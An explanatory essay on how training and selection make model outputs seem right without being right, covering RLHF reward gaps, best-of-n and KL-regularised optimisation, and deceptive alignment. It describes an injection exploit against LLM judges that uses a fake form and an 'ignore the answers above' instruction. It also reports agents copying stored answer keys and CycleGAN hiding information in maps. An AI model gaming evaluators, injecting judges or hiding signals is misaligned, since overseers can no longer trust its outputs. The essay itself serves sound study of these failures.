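# How a neural network's outputs can be optimised to seem right without the system pursuing any goal of its own

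## What does it mean for an output to be optimised to seem right?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how bad the network's outputs are, and then run an algorithm called gradient descent to set the weights. For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps on new examples, often millions of times.

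A language model takes in text and produces text. At each step, the network gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. A program draws one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The weights therefore fix the probability of every complete output y for any prompt x. Researchers write this as π(y | x) and call it a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for its own actions. Training a policy moves probability from some outputs to others.

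In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token of existing text. Pretraining alone does not produce an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

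The further training needs an evaluator to judge outputs, which may be a person, a suite of software tests, or another neural network. An output seems right if it scores well with the evaluator, and it is right if it meets the standard the designers intended, whether or not the evaluator can check that. An output that meets one of these conditions usually meets the other too; otherwise this kind of training would be useless.

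### Training on human judgements

For many tasks, nobody can write the intended standard as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. People can still recognise a well-scrambled egg, and the method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on that ability. People first compare pairs of outputs and record which they prefer. Developers use these records to train a second network, the reward model, to predict the preferences by giving any output a single number. The original network, called the policy, then produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring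 outputs more probable.

In 2017, the outputs were simulated robots' movements and Atari gameplay. Human raters watched two clips of one or two seconds each and took three to five seconds to choose between them. With 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The policy trained entirely on scores from the reward model, which made the method practical because a policy may need thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to watch.

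Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the recipe to GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained the model directly on these. The contractors then ranked outputs to provide data for the reward model. They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Their preference measures approval, but accuracy improved too. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the new models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The team noted that it had trained for the approval of "a specific group of people", mostly its contractors and researchers.

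According to Lambert, developers now combine RLHF with training on worked examples and with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer. This program is also an evaluator, and someone had to decide what it would check.

### Optimised and optimiser

Training a policy this way does not imply that it is *trying* to please its evaluator, though that description may sometimes be correct.

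The AI researcher Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), was worried that programmers might create optimisers without noticing. A team searching for a network that earns high reward could end up with one that itself searches for actions, using a criterion of its own. Recognising such a network requires a definition of optimisation, and it isn't enough to check whether a quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. A bottle cap passes that test, in a counterexample Filan credits largely to Abram Demski, because the water would spill or evaporate without it. But the cap is just a rigid object, and the designer, who wanted the water to stay put, did the optimising earlier.

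The cap could be excluded as too simple, since "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes it better than any talk of aims, but that would not exclude Filan's second example, his liver. It is complicated, and without it he would be dead and his bank balance much lower, yet it would be odd to say that his liver is maximising his bank balance. He concluded that a sound definition would have to look at the algorithm inside the system, and admitted that he did not have such a definition. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed one.

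Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reused Filan's bottle cap example and, like him, defined an optimiser by its internal workings. In their definition, an optimiser searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Good results alone therefore don't show that a system is an optimiser. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights, but a network it produces may or may not. An ordinary image classifier has very low error because its training selected for low error, and in general it runs no search of its own. If a network does run one, they call it a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below"), and its objective need not be the one that the developers trained it on. They compare this to evolution,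 which selected both plants and people for reproductive success, though they warn against relying on the analogy. Plants carry out heuristics that worked for their ancestors, whereas people make plans, which sometimes include not having children.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system by its behaviour rather than its internals. Such a system tends to reach a small set of target states from many starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. A commenter on Filan's post illustrated the same idea with a superintelligent bottle cap, with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. Unlike an ordinary cap, which stays on under ordinary handling, this one would stay on even if people were determined to remove it. The internal and behavioural definitions differ on what optimisation is, but under either one, a good record in the usual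 conditions cannot establish that a system is optimising, and a training score covers only those conditions.

An output can be optimised to seem right in the same sense that a bottle cap is optimised to hold water. Some process favoured it over the alternatives because an evaluator rated it higher. That process might be gradient descent on a reward model's scores, or a program that draws twenty answers and keeps the one with the best score. This leaves open whether the network has a goal of its own, meaning an objective represented inside it that guides its choices and would lead it to choose differently if the objective required different means.

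### Three rewards and two gaps

To say exactly what the process favours, it helps to separate three scores that all tend to be called "reward". Each takes an input and an output and returns a number. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction, then tests the matter on human judges.

- The oracle reward, R*, is the score that the output deserves: whether the program works, whether the answer is true.
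- The human reward, R^human, is the verdict of an actual person, usually one person with limited time. Such people take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.
- The training reward, R^train, is the score that training uses. It is usually the output of a reward model fitted to human verdicts, because asking a person every time would cost too much.

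Developers care about R*, can sometimes afford R^human, and optimise R^train. The distance between the score they use and the score they care about splits into two parts:

R^train − R* = (R^human − R*) + (R^train − R^human)

The first bracket is the gap between the person's score and the truth, and the second is the gap between the learned model's score and the person's. If we average each term over the policy's outputs before and after training, any rise in the training reward must be the sum of three changes: in how good the outputs are, in how much people overrate them, and in how far the reward model's scores exceed people's.

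Some invented figures may help. Suppose that a policy answers 100 questions and that every verdict is a simple pass or fail.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct (R*) | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| Answers that a person would pass (R^human) | 55 | 70 | +15 |
| Answers that the reward model passes (R^train) | 60 | 85 | +25 |

The training reward has risen by 25 points, but only two of those points come from better answers. Another 13 come from people passing more answers than they should (the excess of passes over correct answers rose from 5 to 18), and 10 come from the reward model passing more answers than people would (that excess rose from 5 to 15). The training algorithm receives only the reward scores, which don't distinguish points earned by correct answers from points earned by persuasive wrong ones, so the weights move towards whichever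 is easier to produce.

The average gap between approval and correctness can understate how often a person misjudges answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The 55 answers that a person would approve at the start might be 45 correct ones and 10 wrong ones, with 5 other correct answers rejected because they were hard to follow. Training can make wrong answers like those 10 more common even if the average gap is small.

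The two gaps differ in how people could notice them. If the reward model gives a high score to an output that people can see is bad, a person who looks at it can reject it. Wen and colleagues therefore regard exploiting R^train alone as less harmful. If the person is wrong too, looking at the output in the same way for the same few minutes does not help. The gaps are also connected, because a reward model learns from human verdicts and inherits their weaknesses. If confident rhetoric misleads raters, a model that predicts their verdicts accurately will score such rhetoric highly, so closing the gap between the model and the person does not fix the problem.

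R* is also something of an idealisation. In practice, researchers estimate it using several experts with no time limit, or a much larger set of tests. These evaluators are better but can still be wrong, and for most purposes they have to suffice.

### An early case of each gap

Both gaps already appeared in work from 2017. The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that announced the method of Christiano and colleagues. It describes a robot that was being trained on human judgements of video to grasp objects. The robot instead learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on screen to be grasping it. The evaluators approved because a flat picture gave them little to judge depth by. Their verdict was wrong, so a reward model that copied it perfectly would also have rewarded the behaviour. OpenAI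 solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators estimate depth.

The post speaks of policies that "trick the evaluators", and from the outside that is how it looks. The method requires much less. If some early, clumsy movement happened to put the hand in front of the object, and a rater preferred that clip, the reward model would learn to score such movements higher and the policy would produce more of them. No part of this calls for a network that represents a camera, let alone a person behind one. (Nor does the story rule such a network out.)

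In another example, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game of Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The comparisons in these runs came from a program with access to the game's true reward, not from people, so errors in judging could not explain the result. The problem was in the learned reward model, which had captured only part of what the judge was rewarding because the policy had moved on to kinds of play that the early comparisons did not cover. Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training helped.

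The hand and the volleys did no harm and are both in the past, but the pattern continues. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports from his own work with recent language models that their outputs are improving faster at seeming good than at being good, especially where the work is hard to check. This is one expert user's impression, formed on unusually difficult tasks, and he presents it as an impression.

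### Three cases to keep apart

Imagine the robot hand again, and suppose that someone moves the camera to the other side of the table.

In the simplest case, the hand makes the same movement as before when the camera angle changes, and the new angle shows that it is holding nothing. Training selected that movement because it earned approval, and the network carries it out. These are *outputs selected for approval*. The network produces them without having approval as a goal, roughly as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without having that as a goal.

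A *system that aims at approval* would instead represent the evaluator's verdict in some form and choose its movements by their effect on that verdict, so the hand would shift to block the new line of sight. This is a rough guide, since a network trained with many camera positions might have learned the shift as one more habit. Such systems could have different aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes systems that seek reward over a whole episode from systems that seek it for each single action, though the two act alike in typical situations. Real systems may also fall somewhere between habit and aim. Greenblatt sees in current models what he calls apparent-success-seeking, a fairly general tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects that most of it comes from a jumble of heuristics that did well in training rather than from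 a single coherent goal.

Finally, there could be a *system that seeks approval as a means to something else*. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, in which the network has some other objective and scores well in training because a good score serves that objective. In Redwood Research's description, such a "schemer" might want power in the long run and play along with training because training would otherwise eliminate its way of thinking. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in a position paper on advanced AI, also list deceptive behaviour to get higher reward separately from learning misaligned goals that carry over beyond training. Such a system would make the hand follow the camera for as long as approval was useful to it, and until then an evaluator could see exactly the same video as from a system that cared only about approval.

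## How can outputs come to seem right when nothing in the system wants them to?

Selecting outputs for approval requires only a source of varied outputs, a way to score them, and a rule that favours higher scores. The rule can act on finished outputs, the network's weights, or the written instructions given to the network. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares these ways of optimising a language model and notes that none of them has to represent the evaluator's weakness, because "preferentially retaining outputs with high scores can be enough". The effect is easiest to see when the network does not change.

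### Choosing among finished outputs

In best-of-n selection, a program draws n outputs from a fixed policy, has an evaluator score each one, and returns the output with the highest score. The policy never receives the scores, and its weights stay the same whatever the program does with the outputs.

Suppose that a generator answers some kind of question correctly and in plain prose 60% of the time. Another 35% of its answers are wrong and plain, and 5% are wrong but polished. An evaluator scores these three kinds 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. (All the figures are invented.) The evaluator is fairly good, because given one right answer and one wrong answer from this generator, it scores the right one higher in 35 cases out of 40, or 87.5% of the time. Its only ranking mistake is to score the rare polished wrong answers above the right ones.

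A right answer wins the selection if the n draws include at least one right answer and no polished wrong one. The chance of drawing no polished wrong answer is 0.95^n. This includes the 0.35^n chance that all n answers are plain and wrong, so the share of right answers among the winners is 0.95^n − 0.35^n.

| Answers drawn (n) | Right | Wrong, plain | Wrong, polished | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
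| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 81% | 4% | 14% | 0.79 |
| 8 | 66% | 0% | 34% | 0.83 |
| 16 | 44% | 0% | 56% | 0.86 |
| 64 | 4% | 0% | 96% | 0.90 |

With three draws, selection works as a developer would hope. Plain wrong answers almost disappear, because one is selected only if all three draws are plain wrong answers. But a polished wrong answer outscores every right one, and the chance of drawing at least one polished wrong answer grows with the number of draws. At ten draws the share of right answers has fallen back to just below 60%, about where it started, and at 64 draws it is 4%. The mean score rises at every step, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. The generator still writes a polished wrong answer one time in twenty, however many draws are taken.

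The result depends heavily on the score the evaluator gives polished wrong answers. If that score were 0.79 instead of 0.9, they would rank just below right ones, and the share of right answers would be 1 − 0.4^n, which is 94% at three draws and practically 100% at 64. Such a small change in ranking matters because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. For the same reason, as Wahi points out, an evaluator that overrates every output by the same amount does no harm.

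The effect of best-of-n selection also depends on which outputs the evaluator overrates. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, when the evaluator overrates two rare, poor ones, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 as n grows, then falls towards 0.10. When the evaluator overrates a worthless output that the generator already produces half the time, it falls from the start.

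The generator can be far simpler than a neural network. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", short programs that have no adjustable weights and return the same text whatever the question. They used three benchmarks in which a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 marks other models' answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, a null model achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry from a real model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 82.6 and 8.96 for the best verified models.

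The successful reply imitates the layout of the form in which the judge receives the answers. It includes an instruction to ignore the answers above, then a fake instruction, "Output nothing", followed by two empty answers. The team's explanation is that the judge processes the fake comparison as the real one and, given two identical answers, tends to pick the first. This handwritten text scored 76.8% alone. A random search raised the score to its final level by repeatedly altering a string at the front of the reply and keeping whichever version made the judge more likely to pick the null model. The search used a few instructions from a public dataset and none from the benchmark itself. The team also tried ordinary persuasion, having ChatGPT write replies that praised themselves as accurate and complete, but these won less than 1% of comparisons.

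People wanted this result and wrote the text from which the search started. How much their text contributed depended on the judge. With Meta's Llama-3-8B as the judge, the handwritten text had a win rate of 2.9%, and random search raised it to 95.4%. The search used no information about the judge except how its verdicts changed as the string changed. The null model had no information at all, and no weights in which to store any.

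The exact figures apply to the judges tested at the time, and a newer judge may well reject this particular text. The defences that Zheng and colleagues tried did not stop it. When they kept the real form private and searched for a reply using only paraphrases of the form, the reply still reached a win rate of 92.1% with the small Llama judge. A filter for improbable strings of text did not catch the handwritten version.

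### Changing the weights

Training leaves a lasting change in the network, which best-of-n does not, but the evaluator's contribution can be just as small. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the algorithm draws an output y for an input x, obtains its score r(x, y), and changes the weights by

η · (r(x, y) − r̄) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here η is a small step size, r̄ is the average score, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The update makes outputs that score above average more probable and those that score below average less probable. The evaluator supplies only the score, and the direction is computed from the network's own record of how it produced y. The calculation is the same whether y is true or false and whether the score came from a person, a reward model or a coin toss.

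To see what this rule does over time, assume for simplicity that the policy has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of answer. The average push on that number is then the kind's share of the answers times its score minus the average score. At the start the average is 0.63, so the push on right answers is 0.60 × (0.80 − 0.63), or about +0.10. The push on plain wrong answers is about −0.12, and on polished wrong ones only +0.01, because they are rare. Early training therefore mostly replaces plain wrong answers with right ones, which raises the average. Once polished wrong answers outnumber plain wrong ones by more than five to one, the average exceeds 0.8, so right answers score below average and the rule begins to make them less probable. This happens without any change to the evaluator, the rule or the purpose of any part of the network.

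If training continued indefinitely, this policy would end up giving only polished wrong answers. Developers usually restrain it with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the original. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new and its old probability, then average over the new policy's outputs. The result is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two policies separate. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the resulting objective, which is to find the policy π that maximises

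E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where E is the average over π's outputs and π_base is the original policy. The solution has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. A short calculation shows why this is the best policy. Call it π_r. For any other policy π, the objective equals (1/β) · (log Z − KL(π ‖ π_r)). KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when it is zero, which means that π is π_r itself. A larger β means a weaker penalty and harder optimisation. (Some sources, among them the survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put β in front of the KL term, so there a larger β means gentler optimisation.)

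Applied to the same three kinds of answer, the formula gives these shares:

| β | Right | Wrong, plain | Wrong, polished | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 84% | 4% | 12% | 0.79 |
| 10 | 81% | 0% | 18% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 62% | 0% | 38% | 0.84 |
| 40 | 18% | 0% | 82% | 0.88 |

The share of right answers peaks at about 85%, near β = 6, and then falls while the mean score keeps rising. At the start, right answers outnumber polished wrong ones by twelve to one. The polished wrong answers score only 0.1 higher, but the formula multiplies their probability relative to right answers by exp(0.1β), so the two are equally likely at a β of about 25. Wang and colleagues call this movement of probability into an evaluator's blind spots "optimization amplification". The formula uses only the original probabilities and the scores, and has no term for truth, the evaluator's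 reasons or any aim of the network's. Real training only approximates the optimum, so how closely actual reward models and policies follow such a curve has to be measured.

Gradients can also produce something that looks much more like a scheme. In 2017, researchers were using a system called CycleGAN to translate between two kinds of image without matched pairs. It trains a network F to turn aerial photographs into street maps and a network G to turn maps into photographs. Two more networks, called discriminators, penalise generated images that they can distinguish from real photographs or maps. The training loss also penalises any difference between a photograph x and its reconstruction G(F(x)), and likewise for maps. The designers hoped that this would make F put the photograph's content into the visible features of the map.

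Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained such a system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained details that were not visible in the generated maps. For example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof was reproduced perfectly, although the map showed only plain grey there. The visible content of the map could not have determined this pattern, because one map fits a vast number of photographs with different roofs and trees. When the team amplified the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained signal all over it, even in areas that had looked empty.

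They then tested whether G relied on this signal. Adding random noise to the map of about 1% of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which disturbs the broad features that people see as the map, had little effect. So most of the information about the photograph was in the part of the map that people could not see.

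The training procedure explains the hidden signal without any plot between the two networks, despite the title's phrase "master of steganography" (the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material). Each gradient step changes F's weights in whatever direction makes G's reconstruction closer to the original. Small pixel changes greatly improve the reconstruction without making the map less realistic, so the loss falls. Chu and colleagues showed that such changes are easy to find by using gradient descent to add a faint signal to almost any map and make G produce a photograph of their choice. The signal needed became fainter as CycleGAN trained, which indicates that G was becoming more sensitive to it. F's weights do come to fit G closely, but neither network needs to represent the designers or what they expected a map to contain.

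The hidden signal made the generated images less useful for training other networks. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes a CycleGAN that generates images of cell nuclei, which are used to train a second network to find nuclei. Adding a filter that removes fine-grained signals from the generated images made the second network more accurate.

### Rewriting the prompt

A language model's outputs depend on its weights and the text it receives. Many systems give the model a stored prompt, a set of instructions that it reads before every task. Developers can automate improvements to this prompt while leaving the model's weights unchanged. A program runs the model on a set of test cases, an optimiser (usually another language model) proposes a revised prompt, and the program runs the cases again. The revision stays if the score is at least as high as before.

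*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running such loops, mostly for reviewing contracts. One loop was meant to improve a judge that rated software quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The optimiser proposed a prompt in which a placeholder replaced the entire marking guide. Without the guide, the judge wrote loose prose with no ratings, and the surrounding software silently entered a 3 for everything. Most of the reference ratings were closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the judge had been giving, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program adopted the broken prompt. This is a clear case of blind selection, because the winning change was an accident that succeeded through a line of error-handling code nobody had thought of as part of the evaluator.

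In another loop, a model examined contract clauses for defects and explained its findings, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. When a revised prompt made the model wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of those terms, the share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding defects did not change. Every language model in these loops belonged to a family released in 2026, so judges of this kind could still be exploited two years after Zheng and colleagues' tests.

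This second loop is a less certain case, because something in it may have represented the judge's weakness. Wahi writes in one place that the optimiser "observed" the judge's sensitivity to keywords, but in another that nothing in the history of revisions had pointed to it. A language model that rewrites prompts after reading failed cases could well have worked out what the judge was rewarding. The contract reviewer did not need to work this out, because it was following a new instruction about wording.

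The evidence is also limited. Wahi ran each test once, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because the systems are internal. The two pass rates, 23.1% and 80.0%, probably cover different sets of cases, since a single set would need at least 65 cases to produce both. A rise of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, but the precise figures deserve little weight.

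Some of the other failures Wahi lists do involve a model using knowledge of the evaluator. Agents with access to files found stored answer keys, and one wrote in its recorded reasoning that it would output the expected string exactly. Runs of this kind scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, while the same system scored 68.1% without access to files. Scores alone do not show whether a gain came from copied answers, boilerplate or real improvement.

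### The results of a search without the search

A trained network can give the impression that it considered several answers and chose the one that would score best. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, explains how it could give the same answer without doing so. A direct optimiser searches for the best response to each new situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it explores a tree of possible moves before each turn. Given an input x, it looks for the y that maximises the score r(x, y). With an amortised optimiser, training instead adjusts the weights φ of a function f_φ until f_φ(x) is close to a good solution across a large set of examples. After that, responding to a new x only requires calculating f_φ(x). Amortising a cost means spreading it over many uses, and here the heavy computation done in training is spread over all the later answers,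 each of which takes little computation.

Suppose a developer runs best-of-64 on thousands of questions with the invented generator, then trains the network to imitate the winning answers, 96% of which are polished and wrong. If the imitation is accurate, the network will give a polished wrong answer to 96% of similar questions at the first attempt, without an evaluator or any alternatives to compare. The search took place during training, and the network contains its results. One commenter on Millidge's post made a similar comparison between RLHF and sampling many outputs to filter them with a reward model. RLHF does the search during training, so it doesn't have to be repeated for every question, as it does with filtering.

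Policy-gradient training is amortised in this sense. According to Millidge, the agents it produces repeat and generalise behaviour that earned reward in the past, whereas a direct optimiser actually aims for reward. The two should therefore differ in unfamiliar situations, where a direct optimiser with enough computing power can find behaviour unlike anything it has done before, while an amortised one depends on how well its training generalises.

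Trained networks may still search, despite this distinction. Millidge adds, with admitted uncertainty, that the best way to reproduce the results of a search may sometimes be to carry one out, in which case training could build a direct optimiser inside the network, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. He thought that current designs made a powerful one difficult, because a network performs a fixed number of steps for each token and cannot easily explore a branching tree. Several commenters were less confident. One replied that nobody really knows what architecture a search requires, and another that a language model can read its own earlier tokens and use them to work through a problem in stages. Millidge also allows for this second route in his post. It matters more than the first for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, since that reasoning can include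 openly comparing options. The polish of a particular model's answers is not enough to establish whether it compares options in order to win approval.

### Does the apparatus as a whole have a goal?

Someone could accept all of this and still object that the system as a whole has a goal. The generator in the best-of-n example does not pursue high scores, but it is only one component. Together, the generator and the selector search through candidates for the one that does best by an explicit criterion, which matches Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser almost word for word. On this view, if a chess program has the goal of winning, the combination should count as having the goal of scoring well.

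One way to test this is to change what earns a high score. If the developer corrects the evaluator so that it scores polished wrong answers at 0.2, the best-of-64 system returns right answers almost every time from the next question onwards, with the same generator. If the developer makes the same correction after a network has finished training at β = 40, the network continues to give polished wrong answers 82% of the time until somebody trains it again. Unlike the trained network by itself, the best-of-64 system adjusts its outputs to whatever the evaluator scores highly, as one would expect of a system with a goal.

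The objection is correct about best-of-n, and about training while it is running, but it establishes something fairly modest. The goal is a high score from this particular evaluator, and the selector has no separate representation of an answer's truth that it could set aside. It picks one of the n answers the generator wrote, then starts afresh with the next question. It cannot invent a better way to raise the score, tamper with the evaluator, or accept a low score now to get a higher one later. People who worry about systems that seek approval usually have in mind systems that could do these things.

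How to correct the system depends on where the preference for polish comes from. If it comes from the selector, repairing the evaluator solves the problem at once. Even switching the selector off cuts the best-of-64 system's share of polished wrong answers from 96% to 5%, the generator's own rate. Repairing the evaluator does nothing for a finished network if training has already built the preference into its weights.

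Stored prompts fall somewhere in between, and the objection matters most in practice here. In *Optimizing the Score*, Wahi notes that a system can adapt without any change to its weights, because a revised prompt, a shared memory or a selector setting carries information from one round to the next. A company could run such a loop for months with every network frozen and every output coming from a model that follows its instructions, while the product as a whole moves steadily towards whatever its judge rewards. An auditor who tested only the model, with its original prompt, would find nothing wrong.

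## What does a neural network trained to judge rightness learn?

Selection and training both move outputs towards whatever the evaluator scores highly, so the result depends on what the evaluator has learned to score highly. In RLHF, the evaluator is a reward model, which gradient descent fits to a record of people's choices rather than to a written standard. Many different standards can fit the same record.

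### Fitting a score to comparisons

To connect the reward model's scores, r(x, y), with people's choices between pairs of outputs, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning paired comparisons into ratings. (Chess ratings rest on much the same idea.) It gives the probability that a person prefers output a to output b:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

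The function σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, write the standard loss as

L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the preferred output, y⁻ is the rejected one, and the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. A pair in which the preferred output leads by 2 adds 0.13 to the loss. If it trails by 2, the pair adds 2.13, and the slope of the loss is about seven times as steep, so gradient descent works mainly on the choices that the model still gets wrong.

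Suppose ten people compare the same two answers and seven choose the first. The loss is lowest when the network predicts a 70% probability of that choice, which requires the first answer's score to exceed the second's by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The score therefore reflects how often people chose an answer, but not why. As Oprea and Bâra point out, a person may weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity in a single choice, while the training signal contains only the winner.

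The scores also have no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between scores, so it doesn't change the loss. If both answers in a pair are wrong, one is still marked as the better one, and the record doesn't show that it is wrong.

Bradley–Terry scores also give predictions for pairs that nobody compared. If a scores 1 point higher than b, and b scores 1 point higher than c, the formula predicts that people will prefer a to c 88% of the time. The network goes much further, because it returns a score for any text at all. Developers usually build a reward model by altering a pretrained language model to return one number instead of a probability for each token. Skywork v0.2, a public dataset that developers use to train reward models, contains about 77,000 preferences, while the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models, about 128,000 tokens, allows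 some 10^51 different ten-token replies to a single prompt.

Even on familiar data, a reward model can match human preferences only loosely. Oprea and Bâra tested ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public set of paired conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, none reached 0.74. Oprea and Bâra attribute the difficulty partly to disagreement among raters, some of whom like detailed explanations while others prefer a firm refusal, and partly to pairs in which both answers are flawed and one is only slightly better.

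### Judges that follow a written rubric

Developers can prompt a language model to score an output against a written rubric instead of fitting a reward model. The surrounding program reads the score from the model's reply. Developers can use the scores to select outputs directly or as training data. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Zack M. Davis discusses in his dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to label outputs in place of human raters.

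A rubric puts some of the intended standard in writing, and developers can correct it without collecting new comparisons. But how the judge applies words such as "clear" and "well supported" depends on its own training, which may have included human preferences. A written standard can fail in most of the same ways as one learned from comparisons, as it did when the judge in Wahi's contract-review loop rewarded boilerplate.

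### Errors that raters share

A reward model can depart from the designers' standard by predicting people accurately. Imagine 100 comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one. In 80 of them the right answer is also the longer one, and raters choose it 76 times. In the other 20 the wrong answer is longer, and raters choose the right one only 12 times. Suppose that the reward model can give an answer w_c points for being correct and w_l points for being the longer of the two. The loss is lowest when

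w_c + w_l = ln(76/4) = 2.94

w_c − w_l = ln(12/8) = 0.41

which gives w_c = 1.67 and w_l = 1.27. The best-fitting model gives length about three quarters of the weight it gives correctness.

This model fits its data perfectly. The raters did choose the longer, wrong answer in 8 of the 20 conflicts, and more comparisons from the same people would only make the estimates of the two weights more precise. The same calculation applies to confident wording, or to agreement with the user's opinions, wherever raters favour these over accuracy. The weights depend on the raters, the task and how often the data contain conflicts, so a figure from one dataset may not hold for another.

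A policy that later trains against the score can earn the points for correctness only once per answer, but it can always make the answer longer. If a second stretch of extra text earned another 1.27 points, a long wrong answer would score 2.54 points, while a short right answer would score 1.67.

Some learned preferences resemble known quirks of human judgement. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and the pattern reversed when the question asked about the worst thing. The researchers compare this with framing effects, in which people judge the same options differently depending on how they are described.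 The resemblance does not prove that the models learned the pattern from human raters, because a scorer might reasonably make its finest distinctions among words that could plausibly answer the question.

### Cues that accompany quality

Without the 20 conflicts, the right answer in the invented data is always the longer one. The second equation disappears, so any two weights that add up to 2.94 fit equally well. Even if the raters cared only about correctness and never noticed length, a reward model that scores length alone has exactly the same loss as one that scores correctness alone. Which one training produces depends on other influences, such as which feature the network can compute more easily.

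In an example from Davis's dialogue, developers trained a policy to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. When they moved the coin, the policy could still head for the right-hand edge. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to produce the intended behaviour. Simplicia, the optimist in the dialogue, finds this reassuring because the mistake makes sense given the training data and is easy to fix. Doomimir, the pessimist, asks whether anyone could have named that particular failure beforehand. His question is harder to answer for a reward model than for a game, because developers have to realise that a feature might matter before they can vary it, and written answers differ in thousands of ways.

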